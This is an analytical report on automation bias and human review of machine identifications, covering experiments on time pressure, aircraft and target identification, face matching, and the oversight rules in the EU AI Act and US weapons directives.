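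A time limit also has no effect unless it is shorter than the time people need. The Adelaide thesis cites research by Özbek and Bindemann in which people who saw a pair of faces for a fifth of a second did little better than guess. After two seconds they were nearly 90% accurate, about the same as with no limit. Two seconds may therefore be too long to test time pressure on this task, but an operator who has to open two panels and call another ship may need more than nine seconds.

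How long a check takes depends partly on what the machine shows. An operator can look straight at an object if the machine draws a box around it, but has to search the whole picture if the machine displays only the word "threat". In Liu, Ghatas and colleagues (2017), *Effects of System Reliability and Time Pressure on Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, 24 students checked red boxes that a program had drawn around possible targets in drone images. They had 5 or 10 seconds per image but took 2.4 to 2.8 seconds on average, so neither limit put them under much time pressure.

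| Program correct | Students' accuracy with 5 seconds | Students' accuracy with 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 84.9% | 86.0% |
| 80% of the time | 85.5% | 77.8% |

The students did well even when the program was usually wrong, probably because they could check a box at a glance. With the better program, they were less accurate when they had more time, as in Rice and Keller's experiment, but individual scores varied so widely that the difference may mean little. Two experiments could also get different results from the same behaviour if they treat missing responses differently. Here the program's choice stood if a student did nothing before the limit, which makes people look more compliant under time pressure. The luggage experiment counted no response as "no weapon", which makes people look more cautious about raising an alarm.

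Experiments usually spread the machine's errors out, but real errors often come in clusters. Rieger and colleagues kept false alarms at least three bags apart and never repeated an error on the same image. Suppose a gun detector gives 1,000 alerts, 50 on each of 20 shifts, and 95% are correct, but 40 of the 50 false alarms come on one night because a new camera is badly placed. On the other 19 shifts, about 99% of alerts are correct, and the reviewer learns to accept them at a glance. On the bad night, only 10 of 50 are correct. The students kept complying after they no longer had to hurry, which suggests that the reviewer might also take some time to notice the change.

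### What hurry costs when the aid is good

The operator is there for the cases in which the aid is wrong, so the total number of errors is an incomplete measure of the harm done by time pressure. The drone experiments could suggest that hurrying operators does not increase that total if the aid is reliable enough, and may even reduce it by stopping them from overruling the aid.

Suppose a classifier gives 1,000 alerts and 950 are correct. An unhurried operator rejects 25 of the 50 false alarms but also 38 of the correct alerts, making 63 wrong decisions. A hurried operator accepts everything and makes 50 wrong decisions, the same number the organisation would get without an operator. Hurry has raised accuracy from 93.7% to 95%, but the operator no longer catches any false alarms.

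The slower review prevents 25 wrong actions but leads to 38 more missed threats, so it is better whenever a wrong action is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a miss. A police force that considers arresting an innocent person this much worse than losing a lead should prefer the slower review, despite its lower accuracy. A ship's captain who fears a missed missile more than a wrong shot should prefer the faster one.

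People can still do some useful checking under a deadline. In Rice and Keller's experiment, some hurried participants were more accurate than the aid, so they must have corrected more errors than they introduced. They may have overruled it only on obvious mistakes, which a quick look can catch. But a classifier's subtle mistakes can be just as harmful, and they take longer to find.

The direct evidence on wrong labels is less reassuring. In the Adelaide experiment, when the program was wrong, students shifted towards its verdict on 43% of the answers they had first called definite, either becoming less sure of their answer or changing it. The rate was similar with 2, 5 and 10 seconds, so more time alone did not protect them.

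Most of these experiments included too few machine errors to measure how time pressure affects operators' ability to catch them. Suppose unhurried operators reject half of all wrong labels and hurried ones reject 30%. A researcher would need about 90 wrong labels under each time limit to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, assuming independent cases. If the aid is right 95% of the time, that means about 1,800 cases under each limit. A more accurate aid would require even more cases, and would also make it easier to mistake a high overall score for evidence that the operator is still checking.

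## Experiments on following and rejecting wrong identifications

Researchers test whether operators are still checking an aid by planting wrong labels and counting how often people accept them. They also need to count how often people reject correct labels, because someone who ignored the aid completely would never be misled by it. Some of these experiments suggest that people defer to machines too much, and others too little. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how good the aid was and what the researchers counted.

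### Omission and commission

Many later studies measure automation bias the way Skitka, Mosier and Burdick did in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). In a simulated flight task, students had to watch gauges and respond to certain events. Some had a computer that also monitored the gauges and told them when to act. The gauges were always right, and the computer was right most of the time.

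When the computer failed to report an event, students using it missed the event 41% of the time, an error of omission. Students without a computer missed 3% of the same events. When the computer recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took that action about 65% of the time, an error of commission.

The gauges were never wrong, so students had no good reason to follow the computer when the two disagreed. The counts do not show whether students failed to look at the gauges or looked and believed the computer anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish these as the weak and strong forms of the bias.

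Identification is seldom so clear-cut. A blurred shape on a screen is weaker evidence than a perfect gauge, so an operator who follows a usually reliable label may be making the best choice even when the label is wrong.

### Looking for camouflaged soldiers

In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At every level of reliability, students relied on the aid too much (misuse) more often than too little (disuse).

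The harm this does depends on the aid's accuracy. Suppose a student working alone is right on 75% of slides, and the student's errors are independent of the aid's. When the two disagree, the 90% aid is right three times out of four, so the student should usually defer to it. The 75% aid is right half the time. The 60% aid is right only a third of the time, so a student who defers to it will do worse than one who ignores it.

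Anyone who gives an aid some weight will also make more mistakes when it is wrong than when it is right. Misuse of the 90% aid may therefore result from a sensible policy of relying on it. Misuse of the 60% aid is better evidence that the students trusted it too much, unless they were hardly better than chance without it.

### What people infer from an aid

An aid can lead people to shoot a friend even if it never labels anyone an enemy. In another experiment in the report on delayed positions, Bryant and Smith had 24 laboratory staff, students and other volunteers guard a simulated checkpoint. Figures walked past one at a time, and participants had to shoot only the enemies. They could recognise enemies by their weapon, uniform and way of walking, and by whether the rifle was raised. In pilot studies, people had held back too often because they worried about shooting friends, so the researchers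 told participants that any enemy who got through would attack an orphanage.

Each participant did the task without an aid, with a rifle-mounted IFF device that lit up blue when aimed at a friend, and with a hand-held map that showed friends as blue dots. Both aids increased the share of enemies shot and reduced the share of friends shot, and neither was significantly better. But both aids worked perfectly, and everyone who passed was either a friend or an enemy, so an unlit device always meant an enemy. Assuming the same would be dangerous in a place with civilians and broken transponders.

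A similar inference may explain why people shot more friends when the map ran 10 seconds late. The delay meant that a friend could appear where the map showed no dot. Participants apparently treated the missing dot much like a "hostile" label, since they became strongly inclined to shoot. The warning about the delay may have failed because everyone did the round without the warning first and had already formed a habit.

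The unreliable map had made participants shoot more friends, but people reacted differently when they could see the uncertainty for themselves. In *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, Bryant and Smith (2009) varied how reliably friends and enemies showed their usual features. When the friends' features were uncertain, participants demanded much more evidence before shooting anyone. They did not shoot significantly more friends, but the share of enemies they shot changed.

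A detection can also be a clue to identity if the detector is more likely to find people from one side. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers searched for simulated people by day and by night, with and without a program that highlighted them. The program did not label anyone as friendly or hostile, but one version was more likely to detect hostile people and another was more likely to detect friendly ones.

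Suppose such a program highlights 90% of hostile people and 60% of friendly ones. A hostile person is then 1.5 times as likely to be highlighted as a friendly one, so if the two groups are equally common, a highlighted person is 60% likely to be hostile. Someone the soldier spots without a highlight is 20% likely to be hostile. A soldier who knew this should demand less evidence before calling a highlighted person hostile, and more for anyone the program had not highlighted.

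The soldiers changed how much evidence they required for highlighted people, but by less than the program's bias warranted. Psychologists call this "sluggish beta", where beta is the likelihood ratio at which a judge says yes. The program helped the soldiers find people, especially at night, and they were better at telling friend from enemy when it had highlighted the person.

### False alarms and misses

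*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared two aids that were equally accurate but made opposite errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching for failures on a gauge. The gauge was hard to read because students had to work out whether its value had left a range, such as 5,500 plus or minus 800, that changed every 30 seconds.

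One group of students had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were right in 48 of 80 trials, or 60%. One caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The researchers told students which kind of error to expect.

| Alarm | True alarms accepted | False alarms accepted | Missed failures that students caught | Students' sensitivity (d′) | Average response time |
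|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.8 seconds |
| Perfect | 96% | – | – | 3.20 | 0.4 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 93% | 35% | – | 2.04 | 1.9 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 100% | – | 95% | 2.61 | 0.9 seconds |

Students whose alarm was prone to false alarms did worse than students with no alarm. They took longer to respond, which suggests that they were checking the gauge, but they still accepted about a third of the false alarms. They also tracked the moving target worse than the group with the perfect alarm, even while their own alarm was silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they did not need to check the gauge during those periods, but the false alarms had apparently made them distrust its silence too.

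The other group's alarm missed most failures, but the students caught 95% of those it missed. In the 1999 flight task, students missed 41% of the events that their computer failed to report. The difference probably comes from how often the aids failed. The students watching the gauges knew that their alarm was nearly useless and kept looking, while the flight students' computer rarely failed. This suggests that errors of omission are a greater danger with a good aid than with a bad one.

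### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports the largest experiment on whether people follow machine identifications, a survey of about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants compared features of an aircraft's wings and tail with a guide to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

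After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, each person had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. The harder rounds hid more of the aircraft. In eight of the nine conditions, people then received advice from a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the ninth, they received no advice and their first answer stood. The survey described the teammate either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training.

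People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the teammate was an AI, the rate varied with an index that combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. The predicted rate was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% for people with moderate scores and 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the low rate at the bottom as algorithm aversion, the peak as automation bias among people who know just enough to be overconfident, and the rate at the top as better judgement.

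The switching rate is weak evidence for this interpretation because it counts a change from wrong to right the same as a change from right to wrong. A higher rate shows that people used the advice more, but not that they used it badly. The top of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

Accuracy is a better test of judgement. Horowitz and Kahn report that among people who did worst in practice, those with more AI background were more accurate when reconsidering wrong answers, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

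Many participants could hardly do the task. The average score in practice was 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have produced 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. People who were better at the task relied on the AI less. Those who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

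People also deferred to humans. They switched to a human analyst's answer more often than to an AI's when the survey described the teammate as fully tested and trained, but less often when it described the teammate as still in training. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary willingness to take a teammate's advice.

### Cadets and civilians

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the answer against the guide.

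| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Model's estimate for following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Defense One (2026) reported this as reassuring news that cadets can learn appropriate scepticism. The experiment does not establish that training caused the difference, and Kahn and colleagues say they cannot definitively prove that it did.

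The groups differed in many other ways. The cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, and the civilians 52%. Most of the cadets were men, while most of the civilians were women, and the civilians came from nine countries. Chatbots also became far more common in the three years between the surveys. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director invited completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest.

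In a statistical model that adjusted for practice score, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 0.4 times the civilians'. None of those other factors made a significant difference. The cadets scored much higher on AI background, but the model provides no evidence that this explains their lower rate. Their military training or greater care with the task might explain it.

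The cadets switched more often when the survey described the teammate, human or AI, as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when it described the teammate as still in testing (4.6%). The civilians switched at almost the same rate either way (11.7% and 11.4%). The paper's summary tables give higher switching rates for both groups, so the difference in switching between descriptions is more informative than the exact rates.

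Responding to the description was reasonable, but it did not help in this experiment. The researchers had randomly chosen whether each piece of advice was right, so the "tested" source was wrong as often as the other source.

### What the percentages count

The 3.9% and 9.0% are much lower than the chance that a person will follow wrong advice because of the totals used to calculate them. These totals seem to include all the easier rounds with AI advice, although the paper describes selecting rounds in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Each person did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice. That should give about 524 rounds for 236 cadets and 1,560 for 702 civilians, close to the 516 and 1,592 in the table.

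The advice was correct in about half of those rounds, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. Cadets made 20 errors in about 258 rounds with wrong advice (7.8%), and civilians made 143 in about 796 (18%). These rates are almost the same as the model's 8.3% and 18.2% because the model used only rounds with wrong advice. The small differences come from the model's adjustments and from rounds it left out, probably because some people had not answered all the questions. The model's 95% confidence intervals are 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians.

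The figures of about 45% for rejecting correct advice are much more misleading. If half of the advice was correct, cadets would have rejected 229 of 258 correct pieces of advice, or 89%, and civilians 90%. People almost certainly did not distrust the AI that much. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the person switched to it, so someone who answered "enemy", got the same answer from the AI and kept it seems to have counted as rejecting correct advice.

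A rough reconstruction shows how much difference this makes, assuming that the cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in practice, and that exactly half of the advice was correct.

| Cadet's first answer | AI's advice | Rounds | What the cadets did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 199 | Switched to the wrong answer in 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 59 | Had nothing to switch to, because the AI agreed |
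| Right | Correct | 199 | Kept the right answer, and counted as "rejecting" |
| Wrong | Correct | 59 | Switched in 29 and refused the correction in 30 |

On these assumptions, cadets refused correct advice that they needed in about 30 rounds, or 6% of the total instead of 44%. But those were about half of the rounds where correct advice could have fixed a mistake. They also gave up about 10% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them.

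The true figures could be quite different, because time pressure probably made first answers less accurate than in practice. The same calculation for the civilians suggests that they gave up about a third of their right answers and accepted only about a fifth of the corrections. They seem unlikely to have followed wrong advice more readily than correct advice, so the assumptions may fit them less well.

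Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. They conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept wrong advice, and that the cadets were no less averse to algorithms than the civilians. Both conclusions are unreliable because the count includes people who agreed with the AI. Cadets were right more often at the start, so they had fewer mistakes to correct, and two groups with the same 45% could refuse help at very different rates.

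The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is better supported. More of them started with the right answer, so they had more opportunities to be misled, yet they made fewer of these errors.

### Too much trust or too little

In the reconstruction, the cadets deferred too much on some aircraft and too little on others. They switched to the AI's answer in 49 of the 258 rounds where it differed from theirs, and 29 of those switches were improvements. Switching at random would have improved only about 11 answers, so the cadets seem to have had some sense of which answers were weak.

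Which mistake is more common depends partly on the aid. The table shows 1,000 aircraft judged by people who behave like the reconstructed cadets.

| Aid right | Right answers given up | Corrections refused | Total errors | Errors if people always followed the aid | Errors without an aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 39 | 58 | 212 | 500 | 230 |
| 90% of the time | 8 | 105 | 136 | 100 | 230 |

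These people use the 50% aid's advice sensibly and make slightly fewer errors than they would alone. The same behaviour is far too distrustful with the 90% aid, which they would do better to follow every time. Real people would probably learn to follow the better aid more often, but participants in the surveys had little chance to learn how good theirs was.

Researchers who count only the wrong labels that people accept will find excessive trust even in people who should trust the aid more, while counting only the correct labels that people reject can make justified caution look like aversion. Researchers can better judge whether people give the aid the right weight by comparing the accuracy of the final decisions with what the aid and the person could each achieve alone.

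*Black Box Warfare* (2026) tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of an AI system that recommends targets. According to its abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. This is the best evidence against the view that military users approve whatever the machine proposes. But the more harm a wrong strike would do, the more certain an officer should be before approving it. Rejecting more recommendations when civilians are at risk is algorithm aversion only if the officers would have accepted equally good evidence from another source.

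People may also pay no attention to the aid. The Australian Army Research Centre put participants in realistic simulations where they had to decide whether to use lethal force. Its researchers concluded that people may not always consider a decision aid's data, although most work in the field assumes they do. Someone who never looks at the aid will reject both its good and bad advice, which could look like distrust if only decisions are counted.

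### How far the results apply to practised crews

Few of these experiments used people who do the job for a living. *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022) studied 22 qualified US Army drone operators who averaged about six years' experience. During an hour-long simulated mission, the operators looked for a person in a crowded area while a program alerted them to possible armoured vehicles, which they had to confirm or rule out. The program was 90% accurate for half the operators and 70% accurate for the others.

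Two standard questionnaires showed no difference in how much the groups trusted the program. But operators with the better program agreed more strongly that they believed the system over themselves when uncertain. The researchers had hoped to recruit 34 people, and most participants arrived after a working day of more than 12 hours. The published results cover trust but not how often operators confirmed a vehicle that was not there, so they do not show whether experienced operators catch more wrong labels than students.

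Experience could help an operator who knows what an airliner usually looks like on radar and may recognise situations in which the equipment tends to fail. It could also do harm, because the same operator may have seen thousands of correct labels and stopped looking closely. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. If that is right, experiments with frequent errors may underestimate how readily a crew would follow a rare wrong label from a system it trusts.

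Experiments with simple pictures leave out much of the difficulty of real identification. A participant comparing a wing with a guide has all the evidence in one place, while a ship's crew may have to find an altitude on another display or ask another ship what it sees. The crew may also have evidence that no picture contains, such as a flight schedule. Mistakes in a survey have almost no consequences, and the cadets received a tiny amount of course credit whatever they answered. People who fear killing a friend may check more carefully, or they may hold fire too long, as the pilot participants did at the simulated checkpoint.

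Whether people see the advice before or after forming their own answer may matter most. In both aircraft surveys, people committed to an answer before they saw the advice. On a warship, the label is usually on the screen before the operator has formed an opinion, so the operator has no earlier answer to defend. Crews might therefore follow wrong labels more often than the cadets did. To test this, researchers would need to show the label first and include a comparison group without an aid, like the one in the 1999 flight task, so they could tell which mistakes the label had caused.

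## Ways to improve review that have been tested, and rules that require it

An operator with nine seconds left can use only help that came before the alert or that takes no longer than a glance. A face examiner who has a day can also form an opinion before seeing the machine's answer, or ask a colleague. Small experiments support some of these measures. Laws that require review mostly let whoever runs the system choose which to use.

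### Telling operators how reliable the aid is

Some soldiers' rifles carry a device that queries a target by laser, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As with a ship's IFF, no reply may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder is broken. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises Canadian experiments on such devices. In one, by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, participants found it hard to estimate the device's reliability, but telling them its true reliability led them to rely on it appropriately.

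The researchers defined what was appropriate by calculating how readily an ideal observer would shoot, given the share of enemies and the payoff for each outcome. They then compared participants with that standard. The table shows why a wrong belief matters, assuming 100 silent targets (60 enemies and 40 friends) and a soldier with a sensitivity (d′) of 1.8 who considers both kinds of error equally bad.

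| Soldier believes silence means an enemy | Friends shot, out of 40 | Enemies spared, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time (correct) | 10 | 8 |
| 80% of the time | 18 | 3 |
| 95% of the time | 31 | Fewer than 1 |

The soldier's eyesight is the same in every row. One sentence in a briefing would correct the belief from 95% to 60% and save 21 friends.

Knowing the device's reliability may not be enough to use it well. In the experiment, participants who believed the device was more reliable trusted it more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. But belief and reliance were not highly correlated, so some participants may have had a fair idea of the device's reliability and still used it badly.

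Operators also need to know what share of alerts are correct, preferably as a count such as "1 out of 10", a format that Gardony and colleagues describe as a best practice. In the experiment by Kunar and colleagues, telling people what share of cancers an aid would mark did not help them, and a reader cannot judge from that figure how far to believe a mark.

A vague warning may do harm. In another experiment in the Canadian project, 28 army reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whether each soldier they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. When they had read before a block of encounters that there was a general threat, they reported more enemies but were not significantly better at recognising real ones, and they mistook friends and neutrals for enemies slightly more often. A captain who warns of an attack without saying how likely it is could get the same result.

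### Help that takes only a glance

A briefing goes out of date when the traffic changes. In the earlier example, 16% of the ship's alerts were correct on a quiet day and 98% during a raid. The obvious remedy is to show the current percentage on the display.

Neyedli and colleagues tested ways of showing the rifle device's reliability, and Bryant reports the direction of the results but not their size. Participants were better at telling friends from enemies when a symbol faded as the device became less reliable. They also relied on the device more appropriately when one symbol showed both the identification and its reliability than when the two were separate. A separate readout needs a second look, which a hurried operator may skip. But Neyedli and colleagues varied what participants knew and saw, not how long they had, so the results do not show how much of the benefit would remain under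 a deadline.

A live figure also needs a reliable source, and a classifier's own confidence score can be badly wrong on unfamiliar cases. IFF has a better source, because a ship's crew often knows from flight plans or radio contact that certain aircraft are friendly. If 16 of 20 such aircraft are answering the ship's queries, roughly 80% of all friends are probably answering. In the earlier example with 100 hostile tracks out of 1,000, a silent track would then be hostile only 36% of the time. If none of the 20 answers, the ship's own equipment has almost certainly failed. Software could track this count continuously and fade every "no reply" symbol as fewer known friends answered. This would warn a crew like the Gettysburg's, which wrongly believed its IFF was working.

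When there is too little evidence to give a figure, the display could show that instead, as *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* recommends.

Designers also try to help operators by explaining the label. An explanation is most useful when it points to something the operator can check, as the boxes did in the drone experiment by Liu and colleagues. Students checked those boxes in under three seconds.

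Written reasons are less promising under a deadline. At 240 words a minute, reading 60 words takes 15 seconds, which is all the time a ship's captain may have. Reasons that only restate the classifier's inputs add no evidence. If a program labels a track hostile "because of its speed and descent", an operator who has already counted the label as evidence should not count the speed and descent again. The explanation helps if it prompts the operator to check a flight schedule that shows an airliner due to descend there.

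### Training and accountability

An operator who has never seen the aid fail may not know what a failure looks like. If an aid is right 95% of the time, 200 practice cases contain only about 10 wrong labels, and a trainee would need about 800 cases to see 40. Instructors can plant wrong labels in the practice cases instead, but they would need to plant many kinds, because students in the experiments by Becker and colleagues improved most at finding targets like the planted ones.

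Planting wrong labels in practice cases can make trainees underestimate the aid's reliability. A trainee who sees 40 wrong labels in 200 cases learns that the aid is right 80% of the time. If the trainee then responded to alerts at that rate, as most students did in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, they would ignore a fifth of the alerts from an aid that is really right 95% of the time. For every 1,000 alerts, they would ignore 190 correct ones. Instructors should therefore tell trainees the aid's true reliability when the practice ends.

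Training should probably show operators the aid's errors early. In the drone experiments by Rice and colleagues, students who got used to complying with a good aid kept complying after the time pressure ended. Such training may take hours, but it adds no time when a real alert arrives.

Accountability means making operators answer for their decisions afterwards. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* starts from the idea that this may reduce mistakes caused by complying too readily with a faulty aid. The effect should depend on which mistakes operators have to answer for. In the earlier example of 100 alerts, 80 of them correct, with nine seconds for each, an operator who considers wrong shots and misses equally bad rejects 11 of the 20 false alarms and 4 of the 80 correct alerts. If superiors punish wrong shots so harshly that the operator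 treats them as four times as bad as misses, the operator becomes more cautious but no better at telling missiles from airliners, and rejects 16 false alarms but also 15 correct alerts.

The experiments by Kunar and colleagues fit this pattern. False feedback about missed cancers reduced misses but also increased false alarms. Signing a pledge, a mild form of accountability, did not help people find cancers. Accountability could improve accuracy if it made people look longer or check a second display, but an operator with no spare time cannot do either.

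### Judging before seeing the label

An operator who gives a verdict before seeing the machine's answer cannot interpret the evidence to fit that answer, which helps keep the operator's errors independent of the classifier's. In the running example, a quiet-day alert was 57% likely to be correct after an independent verdict of "hostile", compared with 22% when the operator's errors overlapped with the classifier's.

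Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiments tested whether inspecting an image before seeing an aid's advice helps people working under a deadline. Time pressure worsened performance with the aid only when the advice came first. This result is encouraging, but it comes from comparing two separate experiments, and people with the aid still mostly did worse than the aid alone. Judging first keeps the operator's opinion independent, but it does not teach the operator when to accept the aid's advice instead.

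The extra step takes time. A glance at two faces can take two seconds, but examining a gun alert properly may take an extra minute. With nine alerts an hour and four-minute checks, the queue described earlier had an average wait of 3 minutes. If each check takes five minutes, the average wait rises by 4.5 minutes, to 7.5 minutes.

It is also hard to keep the operator from knowing the machine's answer. If the software sends only flagged cases, the operator knows that every case is an alert. A supervisor could mix in an equal number of unflagged cases, but that would double the work. A warship's display could hide the identity symbol until the operator has entered a view, but a crew under attack would lose time before seeing the warning.

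### Why two reviewers may be little better than one

A second reviewer helps most when the two people make different mistakes. Suppose a face-matching program produces 1,000 wrong matches, and an examiner who sees only the photographs would accept 10% of them. If two examiners make independent errors, both will accept only 10 of the 1,000.

Now suppose both examiners can see the program's verdict, and in 200 of the cases the faces are so alike that anyone who sees the verdict accepts it. In the other 800, each examiner still accepts 10% independently.

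| What the examiners see | First examiner accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 100 | 10 |
| Photographs and the program's verdict | 280 | 208 |

In an invented example, two examiners each accept 28% of 1,000 wrong matches, and 208 get past both because the machine's verdict misleads both people in the same cases. A manager might expect only 78, from multiplying 28% by 28%. The second examiner catches only about a quarter of the first one's errors, and telling the second what the first decided could make this worse. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* found that people's errors did become more like a model's when they had its assistance.

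Requiring two people to agree also loses correct matches. If each examiner independently rejects 10% of true matches, the pair confirms only 81%.

The experiments on rare targets give further reason for caution, because neither searching in pairs nor taking a majority vote reliably reduced misses. A second opinion is therefore worth most when the second person works from the photographs alone or has different evidence, such as an alibi. This takes minutes or hours and means paying a second salary. On a warship, two people can look at the same time, but they will usually be looking at the same symbol rather than at different evidence.

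### Giving the operator fewer cases

Managers can also make time for review by raising the alert threshold, or by having the classifier give no label when its confidence is low. Suppose a program labels 1,000 buildings a day and gets 50 wrong, and one officer has five hours to review all 1,000 labels, or 18 seconds each. If the officer catches 10% of the errors at that speed, 45 remain.

If the program instead declines to label the 100 hardest buildings, which include 30 of the errors, the officer has three minutes for each of them. If the officer catches 60% of those 30 errors, 12 remain. The 20 errors among the other 900 buildings go unchecked, which brings the total to 32, fewer than when the officer reviews all 1,000 buildings.

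This works only if the program can identify the hard cases. The 20 errors that go through are ones to which it gave high confidence scores, and there may be many more in an unfamiliar place. In *Available Guardrails*, when the mix of requests changed, the classifier had to abstain on more than half of them to stay accurate. Abstaining that often could bring the queue back. Where a mistake could kill someone, a commander could reasonably refuse to let any case through unchecked. The officer would then need colleagues, more time or a shorter list.

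### The European two-person rule

The European Union's AI Act requires human review of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

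The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face caught on camera. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not cover systems that only check whether someone is who they claim to be, such as face unlock on a phone.

The Act does not require the two people to work without seeing the program's verdict. Under recital 73, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, one of them may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system's logs to record the two checks automatically. Two officers could therefore satisfy the rule by looking at the same labelled match and clicking "confirm" one after the other, although their errors might overlap as much as in the table.

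The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In these areas, a wrong match can most easily lead to an arrest or a refusal at a border.

Article 14 sets no minimum time per match, no maximum caseload and no share of wrong matches that reviewers must catch. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports experts' view that oversight depends on reviewers having enough AI literacy, training and authority to notice that something is wrong. The Act requires organisations to support their staff's AI literacy, but the 2026 text reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* does not require them to guarantee any specific level.

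The Act's closest requirement to the experiments on reliability is that providers declare a system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This could help reviewers, but they can't treat a figure from a provider's test as the share of matches that will be correct in a particular city, because that share also depends on how often the person in the picture is in the database.

The duty to support AI literacy already applies, but Article 14 and the other requirements for high-risk systems do not. They were due to apply from August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. In July 2026 the European Union postponed this to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. A system already in service when the requirements start to apply must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems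 intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A police force that installs face-matching software in 2027 and doesn't significantly change it could therefore have until 2030 to introduce the second check.

### American and UN rules on weapons

The AI Act does not apply to military systems. In the United States, the main rule for these systems is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version on 25 January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Those who authorise or operate such weapons must also take appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy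 in Weapons System Directive*).

Requiring "appropriate" care and judgment does not set a number of seconds per review, targets per officer or permitted errors. A fixed minimum of one minute per track would make it impossible to defend a ship against a missile 15 seconds away. But without a fixed minimum, an officer has no figure to cite when a superior wants a target approved in twenty seconds. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the directive defines types of weapon mainly by the operator's role in selecting targets. That role is the same whether an officer approves a target at a glance or studies it for a day.

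CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline was 3 September, so the department may have already replaced the 2023 wording, or may still do so. Congress may put part of the old wording into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill that would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment.

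A revision to American targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In the current practice it describes, a human initiates them. The change resembles the difference between the two Aegis settings, since an operator who can only halt the weapon has to notice the error and act in time. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

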